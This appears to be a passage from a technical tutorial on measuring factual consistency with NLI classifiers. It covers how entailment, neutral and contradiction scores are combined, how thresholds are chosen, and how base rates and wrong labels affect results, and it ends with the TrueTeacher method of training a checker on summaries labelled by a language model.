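Manakul and colleagues deliberately drop neutral in a method that has no source document. They ask a language model the same question many times and test whether its other answers contradict a sentence. Their score is p_C / (p_E + p_C), averaged over 20 answers. Dropping neutral makes some sense here, because an answer that doesn't mention a fact is weak evidence against it, whereas a source that doesn't mention a fact fails to support it. *OpenHalDet* (2026) implements the same method with the ordinary p_C,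 which keeps neutral. The unsupported addition in the table scores 0.33 with the original formula and 0.05 with the newer one, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Subtracting p_C from p_E keeps some information about neutral. Since p_C = 1 − p_E − p_N, rescaling the difference to run from 0 to 1 gives

(p_E − p_C + 1) / 2 = p_E + p_N / 2

The score counts neutral as half support. It ranks the three cases sensibly and separates the addition from the contradiction, which p_E alone cannot do because it is 0.10 for both. But the addition still scores slightly above zero, so zero is a bad threshold for this rule.

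Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, compared p_E − p_C with four other formulas: p_E, −p_C, p_E − p_N and p_E − p_N − 2p_C. For summaries judged against their source, −p_C did best. It ranks texts exactly as p_E + p_N would, so it counts neutral as much as entailment. The long illness would therefore score nearly as well as a supported fact. The result is probably due in part to the tests, many of which used texts that Chen and Eger had corrupted by changing numbers, swapping names or adding "not". Most such changes produce contradictions, so the result is weak evidence about summaries whose main fault is invented detail.

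Laban and colleagues tested this more directly by training a small network to judge summaries from the classifier's sentence-level probabilities and varying which of the three probabilities it received. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Probabilities available | Classifier trained on VitaminC and MNLI | Trained on ANLI | Trained on MNLI |
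|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 74.4 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| Neutral | 71.2 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Contradiction | 72.5 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| Entailment and contradiction | 74.0 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| All three | 74.0 | 69.7 | 73.0 |

Scoring with contradiction as well as entailment improved two of the classifiers by a point or less and made the best one slightly worse. So for news summaries, using p_E alone loses very little, and it is the simplest score that follows from the definition of consistency.

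### A small classifier with three changes

For dialogue, the contradiction probability is much more useful. In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) started with Laurer's DeBERTa-large classifier, which has about 350 million parameters and was trained on MNLI, FEVER, ANLI, LingNLI and WANLI. They made three changes and tested the result on nine of the datasets in *TRUE*, excluding FEVER and VitaminC because they overlapped with the classifier's training data.

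One change was to the training data. In a reply from Q², a chatbot says it loves American pancakes and that they are like Scotch pancakes. The source passage supports only the comparison, but the human label is "consistent" because personal remarks don't count. To teach the classifier to ignore such remarks, Steen and colleagues wrote a list of ten phrases, including "I am not sure, but", "Here is what I know:" and "I love that!". They added a randomly chosen phrase before the hypothesis in each ANLI training example, kept the label, and trained the classifier further on the original and altered examples together, 325,730 in all.

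Another change was to score texts by p_E − p_C instead of p_E. The last was to use dropout when scoring. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too much on any one part, and programs normally turn it off afterwards. Steen and colleagues left it on, ran each text through the classifier 15 times and averaged the results. This works like averaging several slightly different classifiers, without having to train each one.

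The table gives ROC AUC for the T5-11B model from *TRUE*, the unchanged classifier, and the classifier with all three changes. The last three columns show the effect of each change applied alone.

| Dataset | T5-11B | Unchanged | All changes | p_E − p_C | Dropout | Added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 89.4 | 85.6 | 87.7 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| MNBM | 77.9 | 74.6 | 74.5 | −0.8 | +2.1 | 0.0 |
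| SummEval | 80.5 | 72.8 | 76.1 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| QAGS, BBC | 83.8 | 81.6 | 81.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail | 82.1 | 74.1 | 78.0 | +1.2 | −0.1 | +3.5 |
| BEGIN | 82.6 | 80.4 | 79.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| DialFact | 77.7 | 81.8 | 92.5 | +9.1 | +1.3 | +3.3 |
| Q² | 72.7 | 79.8 | 89.4 | +6.5 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| PAWS | 86.4 | 87.8 | 90.0 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Average | 81.5 | 79.8 | 83.2 | +1.9 | +0.8 | +1.6 |

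On average, the changed classifier beats T5-11B, which is more than 30 times its size, but the lead comes from DialFact and Q². On the five summarisation datasets, T5-11B is ahead by an average of 3.3 points. Subtracting p_C raises the classifier's average on those five by only 0.4 points, which fits what Laban and colleagues found.

To explain the gain, Steen and colleagues looked at how the unchanged classifier scored texts that people had marked as consistent. About 2,700 of them had a p_E near zero. The classifier had labelled almost all of these neutral, whereas nearly all the texts it labelled contradiction really were inconsistent. Neutral labels were therefore often mistakes, and giving them half credit makes up for some of those mistakes. Half credit should help less where unsupported additions are the main problem. This is the case in MNBM, one of the two datasets on which the score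 fell, though its drop of 0.8 is within the margin of error.

The added phrases also seem to work for the intended reason. On Q², the presence of "I" in a reply had almost no correlation with the human labels (−0.03) but a clear negative correlation with the unchanged classifier's scores (−0.32). After all three changes, the correlation with the classifier's scores was −0.19, so the classifier still penalised personal remarks, but less. BEGIN is an exception. Replies with "I" are less consistent there (−0.35), so a bias against them helps a classifier on BEGIN, though it would hurt on other datasets. Steen and colleagues traced this correlation to the systems that wrote the replies. In a later version of the dataset, GPT-2 used "I" more often than T5, and its replies were less faithful even when they didn't contain the word.

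The exact choice of phrases matters little. With five phrases drawn at random from the ten, average scores over ten training runs ranged from 82.3 to 82.9, compared with 82.1 for a classifier with the other two changes but no added phrases. Dropout is the easiest change to give up. Without it, the classifier averages 82.7 and needs one pass per text instead of 15. Subtracting p_C needs no training or extra passes, so it is easy to try on any three-label classifier. All the tests were in English, and Steen and colleagues lacked the hardware to test whether the changes would also improve T5-11B.

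### What the merged label hides

A contradiction distorts something in the source, while a neutral statement adds something to it. Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya (2023), in *NLI to the Rescue*, used the three labels to tell these errors apart. They mapped contradiction to intrinsic errors, neutral to extrinsic errors and entailment to no error, and took the label with the highest score. Their test data came from XSumFaith++, which extends Maynez and colleagues' set of BBC summaries and contains 7,527 intrinsic errors, 7,860 extrinsic errors and 7,282 summaries without errors.

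Without further training, Nie's RoBERTa-large checkpoint reached an F1 score of 0.75 on the three-way task. F1 combines missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Training on XSumFaith++ raised the score to 0.81. When Badathala and colleagues merged the two error types, the checkpoint without this training had a balanced accuracy of 76.98% on the original summaries and 80.12% on the extended set. The best of the four existing checkers they compared, which generates and answers questions, scored 65.02% and 74.64%.

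The three-way result would probably be worse on real distortions. Badathala and colleagues made 4,990 of the intrinsic errors, about two thirds, by replacing a name in a correct summary with another name from the article, such as Turkey for Great Britain, and real distortions are more varied. The error-free summaries include machine-written paraphrases, and when three annotators checked 500 of these, they judged about 12% to be inconsistent with the original.

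The mapping is also inexact. Laban and colleagues describe the extrinsic errors in the BBC data as words or concepts that are not in the document. By that description, Schlafly's age of 87 is extrinsic, because the number appears nowhere in the source, yet the correct NLI label is contradiction. A summary can also contain both kinds of error. In an example from Badathala and colleagues, "bronze sculpture of a Hindu temple" is an intrinsic error and "Indian museum" an extrinsic one. Labeling the summary neutral or contradiction would record only one of these errors, but "not entailed" is correct for both.

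Merging also hides a weaker relation, in which one statement makes another more likely without implying it. Mor-Lan and Levi (2024), in *Exploring Factual Entailment with NLI*, studied this in pairs of sentences from the same news article. A sentence supports another if its truth would make the other more plausible, and undermines it if its truth would make it less so. The news that Twitter had locked Donald Trump's account for 12 hours supports the claim that Facebook locked it for 24, but doesn't entail that claim.

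Such pairs are common in the news. Of 293 supporting pairs, 245 (84%) were neutral by NLI standards, as were 113 of 180 undermining pairs (63%). In a sample from MNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses to fit the labels, only 32% of supporting pairs were not entailments, and only 2% of undermining pairs were not contradictions. A classifier trained on such data learns little about the weaker relation. Mor-Lan and Levi tested one of Laurer's classifiers by treating entailment as support and contradiction as undermining. Its F1 score, averaged over the three labels, was 0.54, while GPT-4, given three examples, scored 0.70.

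Merging gives the right answer for a consistency check here, because a summary that reports Facebook's decision from an article about Twitter's has added information that isn't in the article, however plausible. But "not entailed" also covers a summary that says Trump's account was never locked, and an editor would want to know whether a summary adds information or contradicts the article.

### When to keep three labels

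Two labels are enough for filtering out unsupported summaries or comparing a classifier with binary human labels. Keeping neutral separate from contradiction is useful when the two call for different responses. A contradicted claim needs to be corrected, while a neutral one may only need a better source, especially when a search program chose the passages and may have missed the relevant one.

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps the distinction between unsupported and contradicted claims. For each claim in an answer, its method looks for one set of retrieved passages that support the claim and another set that refute it. It then labels the claim supported or refuted, or abstains, and does not treat a claim as refuted merely because the passages don't support it. A reviewer can then see which passages conflict with the answer.

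Testing error types separately also makes it clearer what a checker can do. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) splits a set of language-model responses into two tests. One has 224 responses with errors such as wrong names or relations, and the other has 198 with invented, unverifiable or subjective content. Both tests use the same 153 error-free responses for comparison. A checker that catches wrong names but misses inventions would get a mediocre score on a merged test, and the score wouldn't show which errors it missed.

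A simple way to get three verdicts is to set separate thresholds for p_E and p_C. *StepGap* (2026), which checks the steps in a chain of reasoning against evidence, uses 0.5 for both and treats everything else as neutral. The borderline text from the earlier table (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) then comes out as neutral, although neutral does not have the highest probability. This is a cautious result, since none of the labels has a high probability.

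Three verdicts are useful only if the classifier can reliably tell contradiction from neutral, and some can't. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports that bart-large-mnli gives a contradiction probability of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated texts. *RECOM* (2026) found a similar weakness when it compared language models' answers to Reddit questions with people's replies. A classifier labeled 23.9% of randomly matched pairs as contradictions, and for two of the five language models the rate on real pairs was no higher. Entailment was rare but more informative, at 1.9% to 3.6% for real pairs and 0.48% for random ones.

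This does not necessarily conflict with Steen and colleagues' finding that contradiction labels are trustworthy. Their classifier was trained on more varied data, and most of their texts were at least about the same subject as the source. The risk is greater when a program compares a claim with many retrieved passages, most of them irrelevant. Confusing the two labels does no harm to a check based on p_E, because an unrelated passage doesn't support the claim under either label. Before using a rule based on p_C, it is worth scoring a few dozen unrelated pairs. If many come out as contradictions, p_E is the safer score.

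## Setting a threshold and measuring the baseline against human labels

A developer needs a threshold to turn an entailment probability into a verdict. Texts with a p_E below the threshold count as inconsistent, and the rest pass. The usual choice of 0.5 is a convention and may work poorly for a particular classifier or kind of text. A developer can use human labels for a sample of texts to look for a better threshold and measure how often the verdicts are right.

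Inconsistent texts count as positives because the aim is to catch errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of inconsistent texts that the checker flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of consistent texts that it flags. A higher threshold raises both rates because the checker flags more texts of each kind. Some papers treat consistent texts as the positives, which changes the meaning of both terms, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing numbers.

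### ROC AUC and balanced accuracy

ROC AUC measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of text, without any threshold. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) writes it as an average over pairs. For consistency checking, each pair has one inconsistent text i and one consistent text c:

AUC = (1 / (n_I × n_C)) · Σᵢ Σ_c w(i, c)

Here n_I and n_C are the numbers of inconsistent and consistent texts. The value of w is 1 if the consistent text has the higher p_E, ½ if the two are equal and 0 if the inconsistent text has the higher p_E. Suppose two consistent texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two inconsistent ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The consistent text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 75 out of 100. The AUC gets its name because it equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold.

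When a checker returns only a verdict, such as a T5 model that outputs only 1 or 0, many pairs tie and the AUC formula reduces to (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2. The result is usually lower than the AUC computed from the same model's probabilities, so the two are not comparable.

A high AUC on every dataset does not guarantee that one threshold works for all of them. Suppose consistent news summaries score above 0.8 and inconsistent ones below 0.6, while consistent dialogue replies score between 0.4 and 0.6 and inconsistent ones below 0.2. The AUC is 100 on each dataset, but a threshold of 0.7 separates the summaries perfectly and flags every reply as inconsistent.

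(TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 is also the balanced accuracy of a checker with a fixed threshold. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) calls it macro recall and shows that it equals the accuracy a classifier would have if all labels were equally common. A checker that gives every text the same label scores 50%, no better than random guessing.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake a checker makes. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checkers, none of them an off-the-shelf entailment classifier. On a set of dialogue summaries, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had a balanced accuracy of 68.5%, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa, a much smaller model built for the task, had 68.8%. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 41% of the unsupported claims and 4% of the supported ones, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 63% and 25%. One summariser's error rate was 19.7% according to the human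 labels, 11.7% according to GPT-4 Turbo, and 33.2% according to MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

### Tuning the threshold

*TRUE* chooses the threshold that maximises the geometric mean of the TPR and 1 − FPR:

√(TPR × (1 − FPR))

In practice, this takes four steps:

1. Score every text in a labelled development set.
2. Try a threshold between each pair of neighbouring scores, and compute the TPR and FPR for each.
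3. Keep the threshold with the highest geometric mean.
4. Apply it unchanged to a separate test set.

Testing the threshold on separate texts matters because the best threshold for a sample depends partly on chance. A developer who tunes and tests on the same texts may get lower accuracy on new ones.

Suppose one threshold gives a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.20, and a higher one gives 0.90 and 0.40. The geometric means are √(0.75 × 0.80) = 0.775 and √(0.90 × 0.60) = 0.735, so the rule selects the lower threshold, which misses more errors but raises half as many false alarms. Balanced accuracy is also higher for the lower threshold (0.775 against 0.750). The two measures differ most when a checker is much more accurate on one class than on the other. For example, a checker that flags every text has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 but a geometric mean of zero.

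### How the base rate changes the results

Unlike these two measures, precision (the share of flagged texts that really are inconsistent) depends heavily on the base rate (the share of all texts that are inconsistent). The table shows the results of applying the chosen threshold (TPR 0.75, FPR 0.20) to two sets of 2,000 texts.

| | Half inconsistent | 5% inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent texts flagged | 750 of 1,000 | 75 of 100 |
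| Consistent texts flagged | 200 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,900 |
| Precision | 79% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 79.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

When only 5% of the texts are inconsistent, a team that deleted everything the checker flagged would lose 380 good texts to remove 75 bad ones. Ordinary accuracy hides this problem because it goes up slightly. A checker that passed every text would score even higher, at 95%.

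Macro-F1 does fall. The F1 score of a label is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the precision for that label and R is its recall, the share of texts with that label that the checker correctly identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "inconsistent" and "consistent", which are 0.27 and 0.88 in the 5% case, so it doesn't show how low the first score is. Macro-F1 also changes with the base rate, so a checker that scores 0.77 on one dataset and 0.58 on another may distinguish the two kinds of text equally well on both.

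Researchers also use the name "macro F1" for two different formulas. One averages the labels' F1 scores, as in the table. The other averages precision and recall over the labels before combining them, which would raise the table's 0.58 to 0.66. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the second formula can give misleadingly high scores to classifiers that strongly favour one label, and that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently. They recommend using the first formula.

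ROC AUC, like balanced accuracy, does not change with the base rate. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), a study of fake-news detection, therefore adds average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is more informative when positives are rare.

A lower threshold on p_E may be more useful when errors are rare. Suppose one gives a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.02. Its geometric mean is 0.63, so the rule in *TRUE* would reject it. But in 2,000 texts with a base rate of 5%, it flags 40 inconsistent and 38 consistent texts, for a precision of 51%. An editor with time to read 80 flagged summaries but not 455 would probably prefer it. The geometric mean is a fair way to compare checkers, but it doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake is.

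It can also give a poor estimate of how often a system makes errors. In the 5% case, the checker flags 455 of 2,000 texts, or 23%, more than four times the true rate. Godbole and Jia found a similar problem when they tuned for balanced accuracy. They used the checker Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on RAGTruth, a collection of responses from six language models. They tuned the threshold on one model's responses and estimated the error rates of the other five. The table shows the average gap between these estimates and the error rates from human labels, in percentage points.

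| Responses | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned to match the error rate | Tuned for balanced accuracy | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Texts written from Yelp data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 26.9 |

Tuning the threshold for balanced accuracy made every estimate worse than leaving it at 0.5, but setting it so that the flagged share matched the human-labeled error rate improved every estimate.

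The corrected count leaves the threshold alone and uses the checker's known error rates to adjust the result:

estimated base rate = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the 5% case, this gives (0.2275 − 0.20) / (0.75 − 0.20) = 0.05, which is correct. But if the developer had measured the FPR as 0.18 instead of 0.20, the estimate would be 0.08. This sensitivity probably explains why the correction helped on only one of the four sets. The correction did worst when Godbole and Jia measured the rates on the language model with the fewest errors, because that model produced few unsupported claims to measure them on. The corrected estimates for CNN/Daily Mail summaries were then off by an average of 65.6 points.

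### How entailment classifiers did in *TRUE*

Before 2022, most studies of consistency metrics measured how well a metric's average scores for whole systems correlated with human scores. *TRUE* argued that such correlations don't show how often a metric is right about a single text, and used ROC AUC on individual texts instead. It compared 12 metrics on 11 datasets, in which the share of consistent texts ranged from 10.2% to 81.6%.

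Three metrics stood out in the main results. One was T5-11B trained on ANLI, with the whole source as premise. Another was the zero-shot version of SummaC, Laban and colleagues' method, which applies an entailment classifier to pairs of sentences. The last was Q², which shares its name with one of the dialogue datasets. Q² picks out phrases in the checked text, generates a question that each phrase answers, and answers it again from the source. An NLI model then compares the two answers. For the Schlafly summary, a question about her age at death would get the answer 87 from the summary and 92 from the source.

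The averages in the table leave out FEVER and VitaminC, and the accuracy figures use thresholds tuned on the same texts.

| Method | ROC AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three best | 86.0 | 79.2% |
| T5-11B trained on ANLI | 81.5 | 74.7% |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 81.4 | 74.9% |
| Q² | 80.7 | 75.7% |
| BARTScore | 72.2 | 67.6% |
| BERTScore | 71.4 | 67.6% |
| BLEURT | 71.4 | 66.4% |
| QuestEval | 71.4 | 66.9% |
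| FactCC | 66.7 | 64.3% |
| Word overlap (F1) | 63.8 | 60.4% |

The gap after the top three metrics is smaller than the main results suggest. CTC, a metric that checks for unsupported words, averaged 79.4, but its results are in the appendix because the team learned of it after the paper's acceptance.

Differences of less than a point between the top three methods mean little, because each did best on different data. The ANLI model was significantly better than the runner-up on the BBC summaries, FEVER and VitaminC, and the Q² method was significantly better on PAWS and two dialogue datasets, DialFact and one also called Q². This is probably why averaging the three methods' scores worked so well. In 85.2% of the 25,761 cases where the average was right and at least one method was wrong, the other two were right. Averaging only the ANLI model and Q² gave 84.7, which kept most of the gain.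 Averaging takes a lot of compute for a baseline, though, because Q² uses 11-billion-parameter models to write questions, answer them and compare the answers.

The ANLI model's average accuracy of 74.7% is less impressive than its AUC of 81.5 might suggest. Giving every text its dataset's more common label would average 64.8%, and would beat the model on SummEval (81.6% to 72.9%) and the BBC summaries (89.8% to 66.7%). The model still separates consistent from inconsistent texts fairly well on these two datasets, with AUCs of 80.5 and 77.9. Its accuracy on them is low because the threshold rule weights both labels equally even when one is much rarer.

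Tuning and testing on the same texts made little difference here. *TRUE* also reports accuracy on separate test sets, using thresholds chosen on the development sets. The ANLI model averaged 77.3% across FRANK, BEGIN, DialFact and PAWS, compared with 77.7% when the development sets were used for both tuning and testing. The smallest of these development sets has 671 texts, which is plenty for choosing one threshold. With 50 texts, the difference could be much larger. Each dataset also had its own threshold, so 77.3% is an estimate for users who can label a sample of their own texts. A single threshold for every kind of text would probably do worse.

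### Wrong labels and subtle errors

*TRUE* also reports a manual review of some of the texts that the three best metrics got wrong. The human label seemed to be mistaken in 35 of 80 texts that all three misjudged, 27 of 100 that only one or two misjudged, and 10 of 100 chosen at random. So when three good metrics all disagree with a label, it is worth having someone look at the text again.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, even a checker that made no mistakes would agree with only about 90% of them. And if the wrong labels happen to match one checker's errors more often than another's, they could easily account for a lead of a point or two.

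In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) checked four of the datasets more closely. Four language models jointly relabelled 160 texts from each, and two of the researchers reviewed every text where the models' label differed from the original.

| Dataset | Wrong labels in the sample | Estimated minimum for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 21.2% | 15.8% |
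| BBC summaries | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| VitaminC | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | 6.2% | 3.0% |

In one example from BEGIN, the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labeled "inconsistent", even though the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. These results suggest that wrong labels are a general feature of at least BEGIN and the BBC summaries, whereas *TRUE* too optimistically attributed them to hard texts.

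Nahum and colleagues also found that language models scored up to 15% higher on the corrected labels. That figure may overstate the improvement, because the reviewers looked only at disagreements. Each correction therefore turned one of the models' joint errors into a correct answer, and none could do the reverse. A review of every text might also have found cases where the models and the original label were both wrong.

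Bad labels caused only some of the failures in *TRUE*. In 21 of the 180 misjudged texts, the metrics missed a subtle error. One reply calls "philately" a French word, but its source says it is the English version of a French word coined by Georges Herpin. All three metrics passed the reply. In a news example, police questioned the French politician François Fillon and his wife about claims that she was paid for fake work, but the summary refers to claims that she worked illegally. Q² gave this summary a high score because most of its questions had the same answer in both texts. Personal remarks in dialogue replies caused false alarms instead.

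### Mistakes caused by surface wording

Falke and colleagues suspected early on that entailment classifiers rely on shared words. *TRUE* contains evidence for and against this. On BEGIN, counting shared words gave an AUC of 86.4, better than the ANLI model's 82.6. Consistent replies there overlap much more with their sources than inconsistent ones do (0.55 against 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a good score on BEGIN is weak evidence that a checker does more than match words. On PAWS, the overlap is nearly the same for consistent pairs (0.94) and inconsistent ones (0.93), and counting shared words does about as well as chance, with an AUC of 51.1. The ANLI model scored 86.4 on PAWS, so it must use more than shared words.

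Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of each claim's word pairs that appear in the source. On summaries and long answers, their five checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. The checkers were also more likely to reject supported claims when overlap was low. A system that rephrases its source well may therefore get a worse score than one that copies.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six checkers. Only SummaC-Conv was based on NLI. It adds a small trained network to an entailment classifier, so the results apply only indirectly to a plain classifier. They trained another small network to predict the human labels from surface features alone, such as word overlap, shared names and the length of the source relative to the summary. They classed a text as easy if this network predicted its label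 correctly with high confidence, and as hard if it predicted the wrong label with high confidence. All six checkers did much worse on the hard texts, and SummaC-Conv had one of the largest drops.

This suggests that the checkers use surface cues, but it doesn't show how much. The hard group contains texts whose labels contradict those cues, and some of those labels are probably wrong. *TRUE* found that wrong labels were concentrated among texts that good metrics misjudged. Such labels would make even a perfect checker appear to do worse on the hard group.

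Ramprasad and Wallace's rewriting test avoids this problem because it compares versions of the same summary. They took summaries with known errors, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the faulty summaries in ways that should leave the facts unchanged, such as paraphrasing, using synonyms, shortening or reordering sentences. A good checker should score the corrected version higher and the rewrites about the same as the original.

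SummaC-Conv's scores didn't rise after corrections, but they shifted after harmless rewrites. For most of the checkers, adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised the score about as much as correcting the errors, or more. Averaging sentence scores partly explains this. If an unsupported sentence scores 0.1, adding a copied sentence that scores 0.9 raises the average to 0.5, although the error is still there.

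Adding a sentence with no factual content also raised scores. SummaC-Conv gave the summary "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition." a score of 0.26, which rose to 0.85 when "The summary entails the information the document discusses" was added. This is one of the more striking examples, but on average such additions raised the scores of the NLI-based and specially trained checkers by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as real corrections did. Anyone who uses a checker to rank systems or select training data should look for such filler.

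GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge consistency directly, was the most stable of the six, though it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. It scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was factual and the unsupported summary was false, but in about 3% when the source was false and the unsupported summary was true.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the rewriting test with longer sources. The table shows zero-shot SummaC's average scores on summaries of court judgments. The last column comes from a separate check, in which one of Laurer's DeBERTa classifiers compared the rewritten sentences with the original summary.

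| Rewrite | SummaC score | Sentences labelled as contradicting the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | – |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.38 | 0.1% |
| Synonyms | 0.39 | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase | 0.39 | 0.4% |
| Shorter | 0.32 | 0.7% |
| Simpler sentences | 0.47 | 0.2% |
| Added source sentence | 0.48 | 3.0% |
| Equivalent negations | 0.22 | 56.0% |

Paraphrases and synonyms barely changed the average, though shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. The large drop for negations is poor evidence against SummaC because many of those rewrites weren't harmless. One original summary says that certain neural networks "learn from observations of fluid dynamics", and its rewrite says that they do not, which should lower a checker's score. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for the rewrites, and Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked theirs, so their results for negation deserve similar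 caution. The effect of simpler sentences is better evidence, because the check found almost no contradictions, yet the score rose by 0.09.

A simple precaution is to report the AUC of plain word overlap next to that of the classifier. If the two are close, as on BEGIN, the dataset can't show whether the classifier detects anything beyond word overlap. Another precaution is to reword a few dozen summaries by hand, correct the errors in a few dozen others, and compare how much the scores change in each group.

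### Reporting a baseline

A baseline is useful to other researchers only if they can reproduce it and judge how precise it is. Small samples make precision easy to overstate. The system in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* classified all 15 test texts correctly, but the paper's 95% Wilson confidence interval for accuracy runs from 80% to 100%. Wilson intervals give sensible limits even when every answer is right.

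The uncertainty in the TPR depends on how many inconsistent texts the sample contains. In the 5% case, only 100 of the 2,000 texts are inconsistent, and catching 75 of them gives an interval of 66% to 82%. Catching 750 out of 1,000 would narrow it to 72% to 78%.

A confidence interval for ROC AUC needs another method, usually the bootstrap. A program draws texts at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the test set, then computes the AUC. It repeats this at least a thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If several texts share a source, the program should draw sources instead and include all the texts from each one. SummEval, for example, has 1,600 summaries but only 100 articles, so treating the summaries as independent would make the interval too narrow.

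The checklist below uses the 5% case as its example, with an invented threshold.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Full name and input limit | DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-fever-anli, 512 tokens |
| Label rule | How three probabilities become one score | p_E, with neutral and contradiction merged |
| Threshold source | Value, rule and the data used to choose it | 0.42, highest √(TPR × (1 − FPR)) on 500 separate texts |
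| Base rate | Share of test texts that are inconsistent | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |
| Error rates | TPR and FPR, alongside any single score | TPR 75%, FPR 20% |
| Confidence interval | Range and method for each result | TPR 66% to 82%, FPR 18% to 22% (Wilson, 95%) |

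## TrueTeacher: training a checker on summaries labelled by a language model

Even with a well-chosen threshold, an off-the-shelf entailment classifier that was never trained on machine-written summaries has had no chance to learn the mistakes summarisers make when they condense a whole article. In *TrueTeacher* (2023), Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues at Google tried to fix this by generating over a million summaries, having a large language model label each one as consistent or inconsistent, and training a smaller classifier on the labelled summaries.

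Human labels would be more reliable, but good ones are hard to get in bulk. Kryściński and colleagues found crowdworkers' labels too poor to use, so they labelled 1,434 summary sentences themselves. That is enough for testing a checker, but very few for training one.

### Altered text as training data

Researchers already had a cheap substitute, which was to damage correct text and label the result inconsistent. Gekhman and colleagues compared their method with four of this kind:

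- FactCC, from Kryściński and colleagues, takes a sentence from the article and swaps a name, number or pronoun, or adds or removes a "not".
- DocNLI replaces words and names in human-written summaries, and adds reformatted question-answering and NLI data.
- FactEdit blanks out phrases in human-written summaries and has a model fill the gaps with its less likely guesses.
- Falsesum, which Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *FALSESUM*, introduced, trains a T5 model to fill such gaps with misplaced facts from the article or with invented ones.

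Falsesum trains a model to make errors using a dataset that has no examples of them. Utama and colleagues blank out phrases in a correct summary, give the model a shuffled list of phrases from the article and the summary, and train it to restore the original. To generate errors, they delete the right phrases from the list, so the model has to use wrong ones. For example, it turns "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" into "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". To generate invented facts, they leave out the right phrases during training too, so the model learns to make up something plausible.

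All four methods cover only the kinds of error their rules or models can produce, and sometimes they produce no error. Gekhman and colleagues give an example from a CNN article about a Los Angeles fire truck that sank into a water-logged sinkhole. Falsesum changed "swallowed by sinkhole" to "swallowed by water" and labelled the result inconsistent, although the article supports it. FactEdit made its sentence ungrammatical but not false. FactCC changed "firetruck" to "fire engine". Gekhman and colleagues count this as a factual error, though many readers would consider them the same thing.

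A real summariser made a different kind of error when it produced "A firefighter has rescued a truck that sank in Los Angeles, causing extensive flooding." It replaced several crews with one firefighter and presented the flooding as a result of the accident, when the truck had been responding to a call about flooding. Writing a rule that produces this kind of error would be hard.

### Building the dataset

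TrueTeacher gets its errors from summarisers and its labels from a language model:

1. Fine-tune five sizes of T5 on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.
2. Have each of the five models summarise the articles in the training portion of CNN/Daily Mail.
3. Ask FLAN-PaLM 540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, whether each article supports its summary.
4. Save the article, the summary and the answer as a training example.

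The method needs no human-written summaries of the articles in step 2, so it works with any collection of documents. Gekhman and colleagues used models of five sizes because small and large summarisers make different mistakes. They chose XSum because its summaries are abstractive, meaning they rephrase the article instead of copying from it.

FLAN-PaLM's training had included NLI, so the prompt is written like an NLI item, with the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, followed by the question "Can the hypothesis be inferred from the premise?" The answer should be yes or no. Gekhman and colleagues discarded the tiny share of examples for which FLAN-PaLM's answer was that it was impossible to say.

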